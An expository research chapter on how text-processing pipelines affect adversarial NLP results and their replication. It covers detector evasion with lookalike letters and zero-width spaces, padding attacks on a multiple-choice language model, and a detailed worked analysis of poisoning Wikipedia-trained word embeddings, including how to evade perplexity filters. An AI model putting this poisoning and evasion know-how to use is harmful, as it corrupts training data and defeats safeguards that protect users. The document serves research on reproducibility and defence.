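A model's token limit can cut off much of an input, as Evertz and colleagues' count of vulnerable functions showed. Tampering with characters makes this worse. Mady and colleagues limited their detector to 512 tokens. If lookalike letters multiply a text's token count by 4.1, the detector receives only the part that would normally fill about 124 tokens. A missed detection could then come from the missing text, the strange tokens, or both.

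It also matters which end of the text the software cuts. Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, attacked Laya, an open model that reads a text and chooses one of several listed answers. In one test they added 300 words of padding that favoured a wrong answer. This worked on 50% of items when the padding came before the real text and 14% when it came after. They did not test why, but they suggest that padding at the front may push part of the real text out of the model's 512-token window.

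Chat models also use a prompt template, which wraps each message in markers that show who is speaking and where each turn ends before the model receives it. The tokeniser turns these markers into reserved tokens that the model learned to recognise in training. A test that leaves out the template, or uses one from another model, gives the model its input in an unfamiliar format. Some templates also add default instructions, and some add the current date, so the same code can produce a different prompt on another day.

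Template tokens can also distort averages. If researchers include ten template tokens that the model predicts almost perfectly, the 30-token text grows to 40 tokens while its total loss stays at about 120 nats. Its perplexity falls from 54.6 to about 20.1, as it did with the second tokeniser.

Software can also mistake a marker typed by a user for a genuine one. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) tests a tokeniser-level safeguard that prevents this. The safeguard sharply reduced some attacks on some models but had almost no effect in other cases.

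### A detector and its two pipelines

Developers can normalise text when preparing a detector's training data and again when cleaning new text before the finished detector classifies it. Papers often describe a single "preprocessing" step without specifying which stage it refers to. Mady and colleagues tested normalisation at the two stages separately.

They trained DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, to tell human from machine writing. About a third of the training texts came from RAID, a public benchmark that includes copies of its texts altered to fool detectors. The alterations include replacing letters with lookalikes, inserting zero-width or ordinary spaces, paraphrasing, and misspelling words.

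Normalisation unexpectedly caused deduplication to remove the first three kinds of altered text from the training data. Once the pipeline had restored their original characters, these texts were exact copies of others already in the corpus. On a matched sample, deduplication reduced 1,892 texts to 1,223, a loss of 35.4%, leaving the detector no examples of these three kinds of attack to learn from.

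The team trained models on normalised and on raw text, with and without 30 extra handcrafted features, and tested each model on both kinds of text. They submitted all eight combinations to RAID's hidden test of 672,000 texts. The table gives the results without the extra features, as the share of machine-written texts caught when the detector wrongly flags 1% of human ones.

| Training text | Test text | All machine-written texts | Unaltered texts only |
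|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised | Normalised | 94.5% | 95.4% |
| Normalised | Raw | 79.5% | 95.3% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.8% | 97.2% |
| Raw | Normalised | 96.6% | 97.0% |

The first two rows describe the same trained model and differ only in how the test text is treated, yet the detection rate falls by 15 points. The robustness score therefore depends on both pipelines, not just the model. Someone who downloaded the model and skipped the cleaning step would conclude that the published claim was wrong. Checking the model on ordinary text wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the two rows differ there by only 0.2 points.

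Two attacks, lookalike letters and zero-width spaces, caused almost all of the damage. A model trained on normalised text and tested on raw text detected 11.05% of texts with lookalike letters and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces. Training on raw text raised these rates to 85.78% and 73.80%, and also normalising the test text raised both to 96.98%.

Mady and colleagues conclude that robustness comes from "agreement" between the training data and the test pipeline, but this isn't quite right, since their best combination trains on raw text and tests on normalised text. Their figures fit a simpler explanation, that either the model must have learned to handle an attack or the test pipeline must remove it, as neither happens in the combination that fails.

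Across the four comparisons, training on raw text gained 2.05 to 18.05 points. The smallest gain is weak evidence, because results spanned 10.68 points when the team trained one version of the detector with three different seeds. The models trained on raw text also had more RAID examples to learn from, and 1.54 of the 2.05 points appear on unaltered texts as well, so learning to resist attacks cannot explain most of that gain. The gains of 14.30 and 18.05 points, both with raw test text, are stronger evidence. Training seeds cannot explain the 15-point gap between the first two rows, because both rows use the same model.

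The same two attacks affected Fast-DetectGPT, which has no trained classifier and scores a text using the probabilities a language model gives it. Normalising the test text raised its AUC from 0.604 to 0.875 for zero-width spaces and from 0.683 to 0.873 for lookalike letters. On the rest of RAID, normalising changed the AUC by no more than 0.025.

On two other collections, HC3 Plus and MAGE, the choice of pipeline made almost no difference. The four combinations in the table averaged between 93.14% and 93.55% balanced accuracy, which gives human and machine texts equal weight. These collections contain no tampered characters, so there was nothing for normalisation to correct. A paper reporting only these results could omit the normalisation details without misleading readers about its scores, but they would learn nothing about tampered text.

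The team had also made this kind of mistake. In an earlier version of the paper, they compared two models to measure the effect of preprocessing, but both had been trained on a corpus that was already normalised. The comparison instead measured the effect of giving raw text to a model trained on normalised text.

### Input cleaning works on some attacks and not others

Normalisation can undo lookalike-letter substitutions by restoring the original characters, but it cannot undo a paraphrase, because the wording itself has changed. Across Mady and colleagues' eight combinations, detection of paraphrased text ranged from 75.9% to 90.4%, and cleaning the test text made little difference.

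Khan and P tested a sanitiser, a program that removes suspicious characters and sentences from the input, on attacks it was not designed for. They wrote it after looking at only four kinds of attack, then froze its code and tested it on others. For a version of Laya that they had trained further, the sanitiser reduced the success of the attacks it was built for by 72%, but that of new kinds of misleading sentence by only 27%.

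The 72% covers only two of the original four kinds of attack, both of which insert sentences or labels naming the attacker's preferred answer. For the other two, random character changes and irrelevant padding, the cut was only about a third, so the sanitiser was weak even against some attacks its developers already knew about.

A second sanitiser, written with the full list of attacks in mind, reduced losses caused by a wide range of Unicode tricks from 34.9% to 1.5%, but raised the success of new padding attacks from 21.6% to 26.6%. Neither sanitiser changed average accuracy on unaltered inputs, so readers could not tell from that score which one a paper had used, or whether it had used one. The texts were synthetic, other language models supplied the labels, and each kind of attack had only a few examples, so the exact percentages may not apply to other systems.

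Results for phishing filters are similarly mixed. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) compared two cleaning pipelines. The basic one lowercases the text and removes punctuation, numbers and very common words. The fuller one also corrects spelling and splits joined words such as "travelagency". The team attacked five types of classifier with four programs that make small character changes, kept the emails that evaded detection, cleaned them and classified them again.

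After one of the attacks, logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, recognised 94% of these emails as phishing with the fuller pipeline, compared with 16% after basic cleaning. But another classifier, the support vector machine (SVM), did worse with the fuller pipeline on two of the four attacks, where its detection rate fell from 85% to 78% and from 80% to 71%.

The figures in each pair come from different sets of emails. The team attacked each pipeline's classifiers separately, so each pipeline had to clean a different set of successful attacks. For the SVM's second result, the sets contained only 69 and 34 emails. The SVM's 85% may also be mislabelled. The basic pipeline's emails average 31.0 words in 19 of 20 entries, but the entry behind the 85% gives 42.8, the usual average for the fuller pipeline. If that result came from the wrong pipeline, we can't use the fall from 85%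 to 78% to judge the effect of the extra cleaning. The entry behind the 80% has the expected word count, so this mistake would not explain the second fall.

Extra cleaning could also reduce performance on text that nobody had tampered with. On 88 phishing emails written by language models, one classifier's accuracy fell from 93% to 47% with the fuller pipeline, while some others improved. The best F1 score on emails from later years also fell, from 86.6% to 84.4%, although the paper says that the fuller pipeline consistently did better on ordinary email too. Spelling correction can presumably replace an unusual but genuine word with a common one, removing information the classifier had learned to use.

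### How translation researchers dealt with the problem

Machine-translation researchers had a similar problem with BLEU, which scores a program's translation by counting the words and short phrases it shares with a human one. The count depends on the tokeniser. Suppose the human translation is "WHO staff re-opened the old café." and the program produces "WHO staff re-opened the café". If we split only at spaces, four of the program's five tokens appear in the human translation, because "café" doesn't match "café." with its full stop. If we also split off punctuation and hyphens, all seven do, and the single-word part of the score rises from 80% to 100% for the same translation.

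In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018), Matt Post found that common ways of calculating BLEU could give the same translations scores up to 1.8 points apart, mainly because research groups tokenised and normalised the human translation differently before comparing. Papers often claimed progress based on smaller differences, and many did not give enough detail for readers to tell whether two scores were comparable.

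Post's solution was SacreBLEU, a program that takes untokenised text and tokenises it itself. It can also download the standard test sets, so that everyone compares with the same human translations. With each score it prints a short line recording the tokeniser, the treatment of capitals and the program's version, which authors can paste into a paper.

SacreBLEU took time to become a standard tool. Marie, Fujita and Rubino reviewed 769 translation papers in 2021 and found that tools for standardised scores were still far from widely adopted, and that recent papers often copied scores from earlier work without checking that they were comparable.

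## A worked example: poisoning word embeddings trained on Wikipedia

Some attacks depend directly on which words are next to each other, so even a comma can change how well they work. In *Humpty Dumpty*, Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020) showed that an attacker who can add text to a training corpus can control which words a program treats as similar. They used this to manipulate a résumé search, make a name-finding program more or less likely to spot certain names, and make a translation program turn new words into a word they had chosen.

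The team documented the attack's mathematics thoroughly but wrote much less about how Wikipedia was turned into a training file, so the paper is a good test of how much the missing details matter.

### From word counts to word vectors

A word embedding represents each word in a vocabulary as a vector, a list of perhaps 100 numbers. Programs usually compare two vectors by the angle between them. A word's nearest neighbours are the words whose vectors are at the smallest angles to its own, and they tend to be words that people use in similar ways.

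*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) introduced one of the best-known ways to make word vectors. The method starts from a table of how often each word appears near each other word. In the paper's corpus of six billion tokens, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", while "gas" was about 12 times as likely to appear near "steam" as near "ice". The difference was much smaller for "water", which is related to both.

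The entries in the table are weighted counts, because nearby words count for more than distant ones. For two words *u* and *v*, the entry is

C(*u*, *v*) = Σ 1/*d*

where the sum covers every place in the corpus where the two words are *d* positions apart, up to a maximum distance called the window. Neighbouring words add 1 to the entry, words two positions apart add 1/2, and so on.

The positions depend on the tokeniser. In Ana's version of the café sentence, "staff" and "cafe" are four tokens apart, so the sentence adds 1/4 to their entry. If Ben had used a tokeniser that keeps punctuation marks as separate tokens, the hyphen and the extra word "old" would put "staff" and "café" six tokens apart, and the sentence would add 1/6. With the tokeniser he actually used, the full stop stays attached to the word, so the sentence adds weight to the entry for "café." and none to the entry for "café".

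GloVe then adjusts the vectors until, for each pair of words, the dot product of their vectors (the sum of the products of matching numbers) plus two correction terms is close to the logarithm of C(*u*, *v*). Rare pairs have less influence on the result. In Pennington and colleagues' setting, an error on a pair with a count of 100 or more gets a weight of 1, while an error on a pair with a count of 1 gets about 0.03.

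The other main method in the study is skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), part of a family of methods called Word2vec. SGNS never builds the table. It reads through the text and learns to tell a word's real neighbours from a few words drawn at random. Its vectors still reflect the same kind of counts, and Schuster and colleagues describe the relationship with a quantity called shifted positive pointwise mutual information (SPPMI):

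SPPMI(*u*, *v*) = max{log C(*u*, *v*) − log C(*u*) − log C(*v*) + log(*Z*/*k*), 0}

Here C(*u*) is the sum of all the entries for *u*, C(*v*) is the same sum for *v*, *Z* is the sum of the whole table, and *k* is the number of random words that SGNS draws for each real neighbour. The formula measures how much more often two words appear together than they would by chance.

Suppose C(*u*) is 1,000, C(*v*) is 5,000 and *Z* is 10 million. By chance, we would expect the two words to have an entry of 1,000 × 5,000 / 10,000,000, or 0.5. If the actual entry is 100, it is 200 times the expected value. With *k* = 5, the SPPMI is log(200/5), or about 3.7.

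Because these expressions use only counts, the attacker can estimate how added text will move a word without retraining the embedding after every change.

### What the attacker adds

Schuster and colleagues call the word they want to move the "source word". In the simplest case, they insert two kinds of short sequence to bring it close to a single target word.

Some sequences contain only the source and target words, side by side, and each adds a full 1 to the pair's entry. The others have up to 11 words, with the source word in the middle and the rest chosen to make its surroundings resemble the target's. These rely on the way two words can become neighbours in an embedding without ever appearing together, as "solid" and "frozen" might if both often appear near "ice".

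In the main benchmark, the team attacked 100 word pairs with a budget of 1,250, which limited both the number of added sequences and the number of times any one word could appear in them. English Wikipedia had about 5.5 million articles at the time, so the added sequences made up roughly 0.02% of the lines in the file.

Each pair's score was its rank, which is one word's position in the other's list of nearest neighbours. The median rank fell from 192,073 to 2 with GloVe and from 182,550 to 37 with SGNS.

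The two starting ranks are less informative than they look because they depend on the size of the vocabulary. The team capped it at 400,000 words, and two unrelated words will on average rank somewhere near the middle of such a list. With a vocabulary three times as large, the starting ranks would be about three times as high, and the fall would look larger even though the attack was no stronger.

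The team also inserted the sequences into a finished text file, so no crawler, editor or filter could have removed them. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could time about 6.5% of Wikipedia edits well enough to get them into a dump. At that rate, an attacker who put one sequence in each article would have to edit about 19,000 articles to get 1,250 sequences into the dump. Putting several in each article would take fewer edits, but editors might notice them more easily.

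### What the paper states and what is missing

Information missing from a paper's main text may be in its appendices, in a script it cites or in released code. The table is based on the whole paper, including its appendices.

| Part of the pipeline | What Schuster and colleagues state | What someone repeating the study must guess |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | A full Wikipedia text dump, downloaded on 20 January 2018 | The dump's own date or identifier |
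| Extraction | One article per line | The tool, its version, and how it treated tables, footnotes and templates |
| Normalisation | Not stated for Wikipedia | Whether they lowercased the text or removed accents |
| Tokenisation | Not stated for Wikipedia | Whether punctuation was deleted, kept as separate tokens or left attached to words |
| Vocabulary | Size caps and minimum word counts | Which minimum they used for SGNS, since the paper is inconsistent |
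| Training | The main settings of each embedding method | Little of importance |
| Attack text | Each sequence on its own line, with all the lines then shuffled | The shuffled order |
| Tweets, used in a separate experiment | "Existing tools", with a reference to a script | Which revision of the script, and which version of Python |

*Humpty Dumpty* contains no link to the attack's code. An author's web page for the paper gives the abstract and the conference but doesn't link to code or data either. The code may still exist, and an email to the authors might settle several of the rows above.

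The download date narrows down which snapshot the team used. If Wikipedia was already following its 2022 dump schedule, it only started a new dump that day, so the team probably used the 1 January dump, or an older one if they downloaded it from a mirror.

The missing details about case and punctuation are harder to recover, because GloVe does not determine them. According to older instructions preserved in *GloVe*, EdGENetworks' copy of the software, users must supply text already split into tokens separated by spaces, and the instructions suggest first running something like the Stanford Tokenizer. So either another program prepared the Wikipedia text before GloVe read it, or the team split the text only at spaces and left the punctuation attached.

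Lowercasing is a reasonable first guess. Stanford NLP, which maintains GloVe, offers pretrained lowercase vectors from Wikipedia and a news collection, with a vocabulary of 400,000 words. But it also offers vectors from Common Crawl that keep capitals, so we can't tell from the choice of GloVe alone whether the team lowercased its text.

GloVe's developers left similar gaps. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) acknowledge that nobody kept a careful record of the data versions or preprocessing steps used for the 2014 models. For their new vectors, they name the Wikipedia dump of 20 July 2024, the extraction tool WikiExtractor and version 4.4.1 of Stanford's CoreNLP tokeniser. They also state that they lowercased the text, dropped words with fewer than 20 occurrences, included the news collection twice and used particular random seeds. This description takes about a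 page but omits WikiExtractor's version, which a reader would have to guess.

For tweets, the paper's reference to "existing tools" points to *preprocess-twitter.py*, a short public script by Paulus, Pennington and Wu. The script contains several details that the paper omits. It lowercases the text and replaces links, user names and numbers with standard tags. It has no rule for separating commas from words, so "old," and "old" remain different words.

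The script also shows why a link may not be enough. It is a Python translation of *preprocess-twitter.rb*, a Ruby program by Paulus and Pennington. The translator explains in a comment that he deliberately changed a rule for words in capitals because he did not understand the original. The team looked at the page in May 2019, but it was still active in January 2023, and the paper does not identify a revision.

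Even with the right revision, the output can depend on the version of Python. One line is meant to split hashtags at capital letters, but under Python 2 it leaves the words in "#WelcomeRefugees" joined. Some early versions of Python 3 stop with an error at that line, as one user reported below the script, and versions from 3.7 onward split the hashtag into two words. Users had also posted corrected copies by the time Schuster and colleagues used the script, so "existing tools" could mean any of several programs that produce slightly different tweets.

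### How a different pipeline could change the result

The examples below use invented counts to illustrate how large an effect could be. None of them is a result from the paper.

#### A comma between two words

Suppose an attacker writes "source, target" because a comma looks more natural in an article. If the pipeline deletes punctuation, the two words become neighbours and the phrase adds 1 to their co-occurrence count. If it keeps the comma as a separate token, they are two positions apart and the phrase adds only 1/2. The attacker would then need twice as many phrases to reach the same count.

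If the comma stays attached to the first word, as it does in the tweet script, the phrase adds nothing to the intended pair. Instead, the phrase moves the vector for "source,", which nobody is likely to look up.

Halving the count does not halve the effect, because both GloVe and the SPPMI formula use logarithms. In the SPPMI example above, cutting the pair's entry from 100 to 50 lowers the result from about 3.7 to 3.0. The loss is more serious for small attacks on GloVe, since counts below 100 also get less weight in training.

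The comma should matter less for SGNS. Word2vec weights distance differently because it draws a random window size for each word, up to the maximum. With a maximum of five, words two positions apart get an average weight of 0.8. By default, Word2vec also skips many occurrences of very common tokens, and commas are among the most common.

#### Lowercasing the source word

A word that already appears often is harder to move, because the attacker's text makes up a smaller part of its total use. If the source word appears *S* times in the clean corpus and the attacker adds *N* occurrences, the attacker's share is

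*N* / (*S* + *N*)

Suppose the source word is "turkey", the bird, which appears 1,000 times, while "Turkey", the country, appears 4,000 times. If the pipeline keeps capitals, *S* is 1,000 and a budget of 1,250 occurrences gives the attacker a share of 0.56. If the pipeline lowercases everything, *S* is 5,000 and the same budget gives a share of 0.20. To regain a share of 0.56, the attacker would need 6,250 occurrences, five times the original budget.

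This share is a rough guide because it treats every occurrence as equal, while a two-word line and an 11-word line affect the counts differently. The logarithm also reduces the effect on the pair's own entry. If C(*u*) rose fivefold in the SPPMI example and the other numbers stayed the same, the result would fall from 3.7 to 2.1, which is still a strong association. Genuine uses of "Turkey" would also put it near words about capitals, borders and elections, which would pull its vector away from where the attacker wanted it.

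Schuster and colleagues added their sequences to the finished corpus file, so anyone repeating the study must also write the added words in the same form as those in the corpus. If the corpus is lowercase and an added line contains "Turkey", that line creates a new word and does not move the embedding of "turkey".

#### Filtering and deduplication

For the same reason, filtering and deduplication could not remove the attack lines in the original experiment, but they easily could if somebody inserted the lines earlier. Ana's filter deletes every line that does not end in a punctuation mark, so it would probably remove the whole attack.

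Removing duplicate lines would leave one copy of each repeated pair. If an attacker had added the same two words 1,000 times, the contribution to their co-occurrence count would fall from 1,000 to 1. GloVe gives a count of 1 a weight of about 0.03, so hardly any of that part of the attack would remain. The 11-word sequences would survive wherever their wording differed. Deduplicating whole articles would also miss pairs hidden inside longer texts, where a real Wikipedia attacker would have to put them.

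#### The vocabulary cap

Embedding programs drop rare words to save memory, and most distinct words in any corpus are rare. *Word Embeddings*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an example with three million tokens. Dropping words that occur fewer than ten times cuts the vocabulary from about 86,000 words to 17,997, but the dropped words make up only 5% of the tokens.

An attacker may want to give a meaning to an invented word, which occurs only where the attacker adds it. When the vocabulary size is capped, such a word is probably kept with 1,250 occurrences but not with 20. The vocabulary that Carlson and colleagues built from Wikipedia and news contains 1,291,146 words, each with at least 20 occurrences. A cap of 400,000 would drop about 890,000 of them, and an invented word with only 20 occurrences would be among the first dropped.

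The earlier stages also affect which words enter the vocabulary. If "Who", "who" and "WHO" are separate words, or if "café." is separate from "café", the extra forms take up places in the vocabulary and displace rarer words. An invented word might therefore fit within the vocabulary cap if the corpus is lowercased, but not if it keeps capitals.

#### The order of the lines

Schuster and colleagues say that Word2vec depends somewhat on the order of lines in the training file. They found their attack much more effective when they put the attack's lines at the end, but they shuffled all the lines for the benchmark rather than use this advantage. An appendix, however, suggests that line order does not matter for Word2vec.

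We can't tell from the paper how large the effect of line order is, but we would expect one. Word2vec updates its vectors as it goes through the corpus, so the last lines of a file can make the final changes to a word's vector. GloVe adds up the co-occurrence counts for the whole corpus before training, so line order should not affect them. Someone who appended the attack lines and forgot to shuffle could therefore get roughly the published GloVe result but an SGNS result that is too good.

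### Evidence that the attack tolerates a different corpus

The paper's transfer tests, in which the attacker prepares the sequences under different conditions from the victim's, suggest that the attack would not fail without the original file, although the illustrations might give that impression.

In one test, the attacker planned the sequences using only a random 10% of Wikipedia's articles. The median rank was 2, the same as with the full corpus. The attack also worked about as well when the victim trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and Common Crawl text.

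These results suggest that the missing dump identifier is unimportant. Two dumps from a few weeks apart share nearly all their text. If the attacker's estimates remain good enough with only a 10% sample of the articles, a few weeks of edits should hardly affect them, unless the source word became much more common in that time.

The mixed corpus is also reassuring about changes in word counts. Adding web text must make most source words appear more often, which reduces the attacker's share just as lowercasing does in the "turkey" example. However, a median over 100 pairs does not show what happened to the words whose counts rose most, because half of the pairs could have done much worse without changing it.

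We learn little about case and punctuation from either test. The tests changed which text was in the corpus, but the sample and the full corpus presumably went through the same extraction, normalisation and tokenisation, so case and punctuation were handled the same way in both. A better check would be to plan the attack on a lowercase corpus without punctuation and then train on one that keeps capitals and punctuation.

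The attack transferred less well between embedding methods. When the attacker prepared the sequences for one method and the victim used another, the median ranks in the two tests were 110 and 152. Both are still far better for the attacker than the unpoisoned ranks, and both are in the top 0.04% of a 400,000-word vocabulary. But a search engine that adds a word's ten nearest neighbours to each query would not use a neighbour at rank 110, so whether the attack succeeded would depend on how the victim used the vectors.

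Carlson and colleagues provide some separate evidence of how much embeddings change with the corpus. Their 2024 vectors came from a newer Wikipedia dump, a different mix of news and a much larger vocabulary than the 2014 vectors, which did not include the word "covid". On a standard test of analogies, such as completing "Athens is to Greece as Berlin is to", the 300-dimensional versions scored 0.718 and 0.717. On one test of word similarity, the score fell from 0.544 to 0.486. The general structure of an embedding seems fairly stable across pipelines, but the position of a single word may not be.

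### Testing the perplexity defence

Because the inserted sequences are not normal English, a defender can try to catch them by calculating each sentence's perplexity with a language model and deleting the sentences with the highest perplexity. Schuster and colleagues tested this defence and found that an attacker can evade it by generating more plausible text.

An attacker can improve the poisoned text's chance of passing the filter by writing "source and target" instead of "source target". The longer phrase reads more naturally, so a language model will usually assign it a lower perplexity. However, the extra word puts the pair two positions apart, which halves its GloVe weight and somewhat weakens the attack.

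If the defence sets its threshold at the corpus's median perplexity, it removes half of the genuine sentences along with the attack. Some of these contain the source word, and losing them makes that word's embedding easier to move.

The share formula shows how this can cancel out the benefit. Suppose the source word appears 1,000 times in genuine text and 1,250 times in attack text, and the filter removes half of each. The attacker's share stays at 0.56, so the defence has not helped. If the filter removes half of the genuine uses and 90% of the attack text, the share falls to 0.20. The percentage of attack lines removed is therefore hard to interpret without the percentage of genuine lines removed.

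Repeating this test requires the exact language model, its tokeniser, and the perplexity threshold. It also requires the attack sequences in their original and disguised forms, because a different set of disguised sentences could be easier or harder to catch.

They must also know how to divide the text. The training file has one article per line, while each attack sequence is on its own line. If the program scores whole lines, it will compare two-word fragments with complete articles. To score sentences, it must first split the articles, which is hard because the file has no punctuation.

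The form of the text also matters for the language model. Most language models learned from text with normal capitals and punctuation, so if the training file is lowercase and unpunctuated, genuine sentences will also differ from what the model learned from, and the gap between them and the attack text may shrink. The defender could avoid this by filtering before normalisation, but in the original experiment the attack lines did not exist until after that stage. We would need to know which version of the text the team gave to the language model.

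The inconsistency about SGNS's minimum word count also matters most here. The paper lists a minimum of 0, but in its results for the perplexity defence, words with fewer than five occurrences drop out of the vocabulary. Five is the default in Gensim, a widely used Word2vec library, so the listed setting may be wrong. If the filter leaves a source word in only two sentences, the word still gets a vector with a minimum of 0, though probably a poor one. With a minimum of five it gets no vector, and the attack fails on that word even if one of the remaining sentences is an attack sentence.

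### Which claims should survive a different pipeline

The central claim, that a fairly small amount of added text can make two unrelated words close neighbours, should hold for almost any reasonable way of preparing Wikipedia. Every pipeline in this example produces counts of nearby words, and both embedding methods learn from those counts. The fall in rank was also so large that an attack several times weaker would still succeed. A replication that got a median rank of 20 with GloVe would differ from the published figure by a factor of ten but support the same conclusion.

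The claim that the attacker does not need the victim's exact corpus also seems solid, since the team tested it with a 10% sample and with a mixed corpus. The claim that attackers can evade a perplexity filter probably holds in general too, because ordinary sentences can put two chosen words close together. How much evasion weakens the attack will depend on the filter.

The claim that GloVe is easier to poison than SGNS is less certain. The ranks of 2 and 37 are consistent with it, but they come from particular settings for each method, and line order may affect only one of the methods. Someone who gets the opposite result should check the shuffling and the minimum word count before concluding that the original was wrong.

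A reproduction is unlikely to match the exact ranks, because the starting ranks of 192,073 and 182,550 depend mostly on the size of the vocabulary, and final ranks such as 2, 37, 110 and 152 depend on how many other words lie close to the target. The budget of 1,250 was enough for the median pair in this corpus, but a source word that lowercasing merges with a common name could need several times as much, and an invented word might need far less, as long as it is included in the vocabulary.

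## How to reproduce a result when details are missing

Anyone who repeats a study without its full text pipeline has to guess the missing parts. The procedure below records the guesses so that readers can tell which results depend on them. The six steps are to state the claim and the tolerance, list every unreported choice, recover what you can, match the result without the attack, vary what is still unknown, and report the range.

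### Decide what counts as the same result

*Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) cites a distinction between reproducing a value, a finding and a conclusion. For the word-embedding attack, the value is the median rank of 2, the finding is that GloVe is more vulnerable, and the conclusion is that a small amount of added text can have a large effect. A second team can fail to reproduce the value and still support the conclusion, so it should decide which of the three it is testing before it sees any scores.

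Exact agreement is too strict a standard for most values. According to the same paper, a 2021 review of repeated language-processing experiments found that only 14% of scores matched the originals exactly. About 59% were worse, and a quarter of the deviations were larger than 5%.

If researchers don't decide in advance how far a reproduced score may differ from the original, they can reach different conclusions from similar results. *Quantified Reproducibility Assessment of NLP Results* (Belz, Popović and Mille, 2022) describes four teams that repeated a study of programs for grading language learners' essays. All four found similarly large differences from the original scores, but only one concluded that its reproduction had failed.

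A tolerance can cover both the number and the conclusion. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) checks whether a new effect size is within 0.05 of the original, or within 0.20 under a looser standard, and separately whether the conclusion is the same. For a poisoning attack, a team might require a success rate within five percentage points of the published one and a clear difference between the poisoned and clean models.

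The tolerance should be at least as wide as the ordinary variation between runs. Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, recommends measuring that variation first by repeating the experiment without changing anything. Only a difference larger than this variation is evidence that a pipeline choice matters.

### List the missing choices and recover what you can

The first step is to go through every stage of the pipeline, including steps that seem too routine to matter, and write down what the paper states, what it leaves out and which alternatives are plausible. The next step is to look for evidence, starting with released code and the tools the paper cites, then archived web pages, reported word counts and the authors.

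Word counts are useful because anyone can compare them before training a model. van der Togt, Tiyavorabun and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated a study of the word lists that researchers use to measure bias in embeddings. They had no code and only a vague description of the tokenisation, but the original paper reported the size of each corpus.

| Corpus | Total words, original | Total words, repeat | Vocabulary, original | Vocabulary, repeat |
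|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 7.24 million | 7.22 million | 162,998 | 109,713 |
| WikiText | 99.2 million | 87.1 million | 546,828 | 228,318 |
| Goodreads, romance | 24.9 million | 24.7 million | 214,572 | 249,114 |
| Goodreads, history and biography | 14.3 million | 14.2 million | 163,171 | 193,012 |

The word totals nearly match except for WikiText, but the new vocabulary is too small for two of the corpora and too large for the other two. A single missed step, such as lowercasing, would change all four vocabulary sizes in the same direction, so there must be at least two differences. The team tried many strategies and never matched the sizes. It noted that WikiText's official statistics are much closer to its count than to the original paper's, so the error may be in the original paper's count.

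Contacting a paper's authors can often help. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, write that Edward Raff's success rate in reproducing machine-learning papers rose by about 20 percentage points after he contacted the authors. But authors' answers can leave details unresolved. One of the original authors replied quickly to van der Togt and colleagues and described her processing steps, but the minimum word count was inconsistent in both the paper and the emails. The team therefore trained embeddings with minimums of 0, 10 and 100, and the paper's main conclusions still held.

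### Match the clean result before running the attack

The next step is to check that the system performs as reported when nobody is attacking it. If the published detector catches 93% of ordinary test cases and yours catches 85%, a different attack success rate may only mean that you have a different detector. You should adjust settings on clean data alone, because if you keep adjusting until the attack reaches its published figure, the match is no longer evidence that you reproduced the result.

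A mismatch at this stage may come from the software environment rather than the text. Belz lists eight scores for one version of the essay grader, ranging from 0.680 to 0.732. One researcher, Bestgen, ran the original code with its original seed and got 0.680 on a Mac and 0.722 in a Docker container, which packages a program with the software it needs. The published score was 0.726. Changing tokenisers to close the gap between the Mac score and the published one would have been a mistake, because most of that gap came from the software environment.

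A match doesn't prove that the pipelines are the same, either. With Mady and colleagues' detector, only tampered text revealed the difference.

### How many runs to do

If three snapshots, two extractors and three tokenisers are still plausible, there are 18 combinations, and running each with five seeds takes 90 runs. A smaller design starts from the most likely combination and changes one choice at a time. It has six settings (the starting combination, two with other snapshots, one with the other extractor and two with other tokenisers), which take 30 runs with five seeds each. At four hours a run, the full design takes 360 hours and the smaller one takes 120.

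Changing one choice at a time from the baseline misses interactions, in which two changes together have an effect that neither has alone. Suppose an attacker plants two words side by side in a Wikipedia article, and an editor adds a footnote marker, "[1]", between them. The baseline extractor removes such markers, and the baseline tokeniser discards punctuation and numbers. If only the extractor changes, the tokeniser still discards the marker. If only the tokeniser changes, the extractor has already removed the marker. If both change, three extra tokens separate the words, and GloVe gives the pair a quarter of its baseline weight.

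| Design | Settings | Runs | Hours | Can it find interactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination, five seeds | 18 | 90 | 360 | Yes |
| One change at a time, five seeds | 6 | 30 | 120 | No |
| Every combination with one seed, plus four more seeds for the baseline | 18 | 22 | 88 | Only large ones |

The last design often gives the most information per run. Each extractor appears in nine combinations and each tokeniser in six, so even one seed per combination measures their average effects fairly well. The extra baseline runs show how much scores vary by chance. The design assumes that this variation is about the same in every setting, so any surprising combination needs more seeds.

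Some choices can be tested by comparing files, without training runs. The comparison can show whether two snapshots have identical text on the relevant pages, or whether two extractors produce the same tokens around the planted words.

The report should then give the result for every setting, with the lowest and highest values and the published figure beside them, since an average can hide a pipeline in which the attack fails. The range isn't a confidence interval, because the settings are a researcher's guesses and the original experiment may have used different ones.

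### Hiding authorship with lost word lists

In *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026) had to fill several gaps of this kind. For the original 2012 experiment, Brennan and colleagues collected at least 6,500 words of earlier writing from each of 45 people, along with two new essays of about 500 words. The writers disguised their style however they liked in one essay, a defence known as obfuscation, and imitated the novelist Cormac McCarthy in the other. The researchers then trained a classifier on the earlier writing and used it to predict who wrote each essay.

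The classifier used 557 style features, and some of their definitions were no longer available. Wang and colleagues could not recover the lists of common two- and three-character sequences, so they took the most frequent sequences from the Brown corpus, a standard collection of English texts. They also couldn't find the original set of 22 part-of-speech tags, which label words as nouns, verbs and so on, so they substituted a widely used set of 17. They rebuilt the other features by consulting the public code of JStylo, an authorship-analysis program.

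The 2012 paper did not give the classifier's settings either. The team searched for settings that worked well on the earlier writing. With 40 candidate authors, they identified the right one 82.1% of the time, almost exactly the published accuracy. The search never used the disguised essays, so the team could not have steered it towards the published result. Many other settings did about as well, so the missing values probably mattered little.

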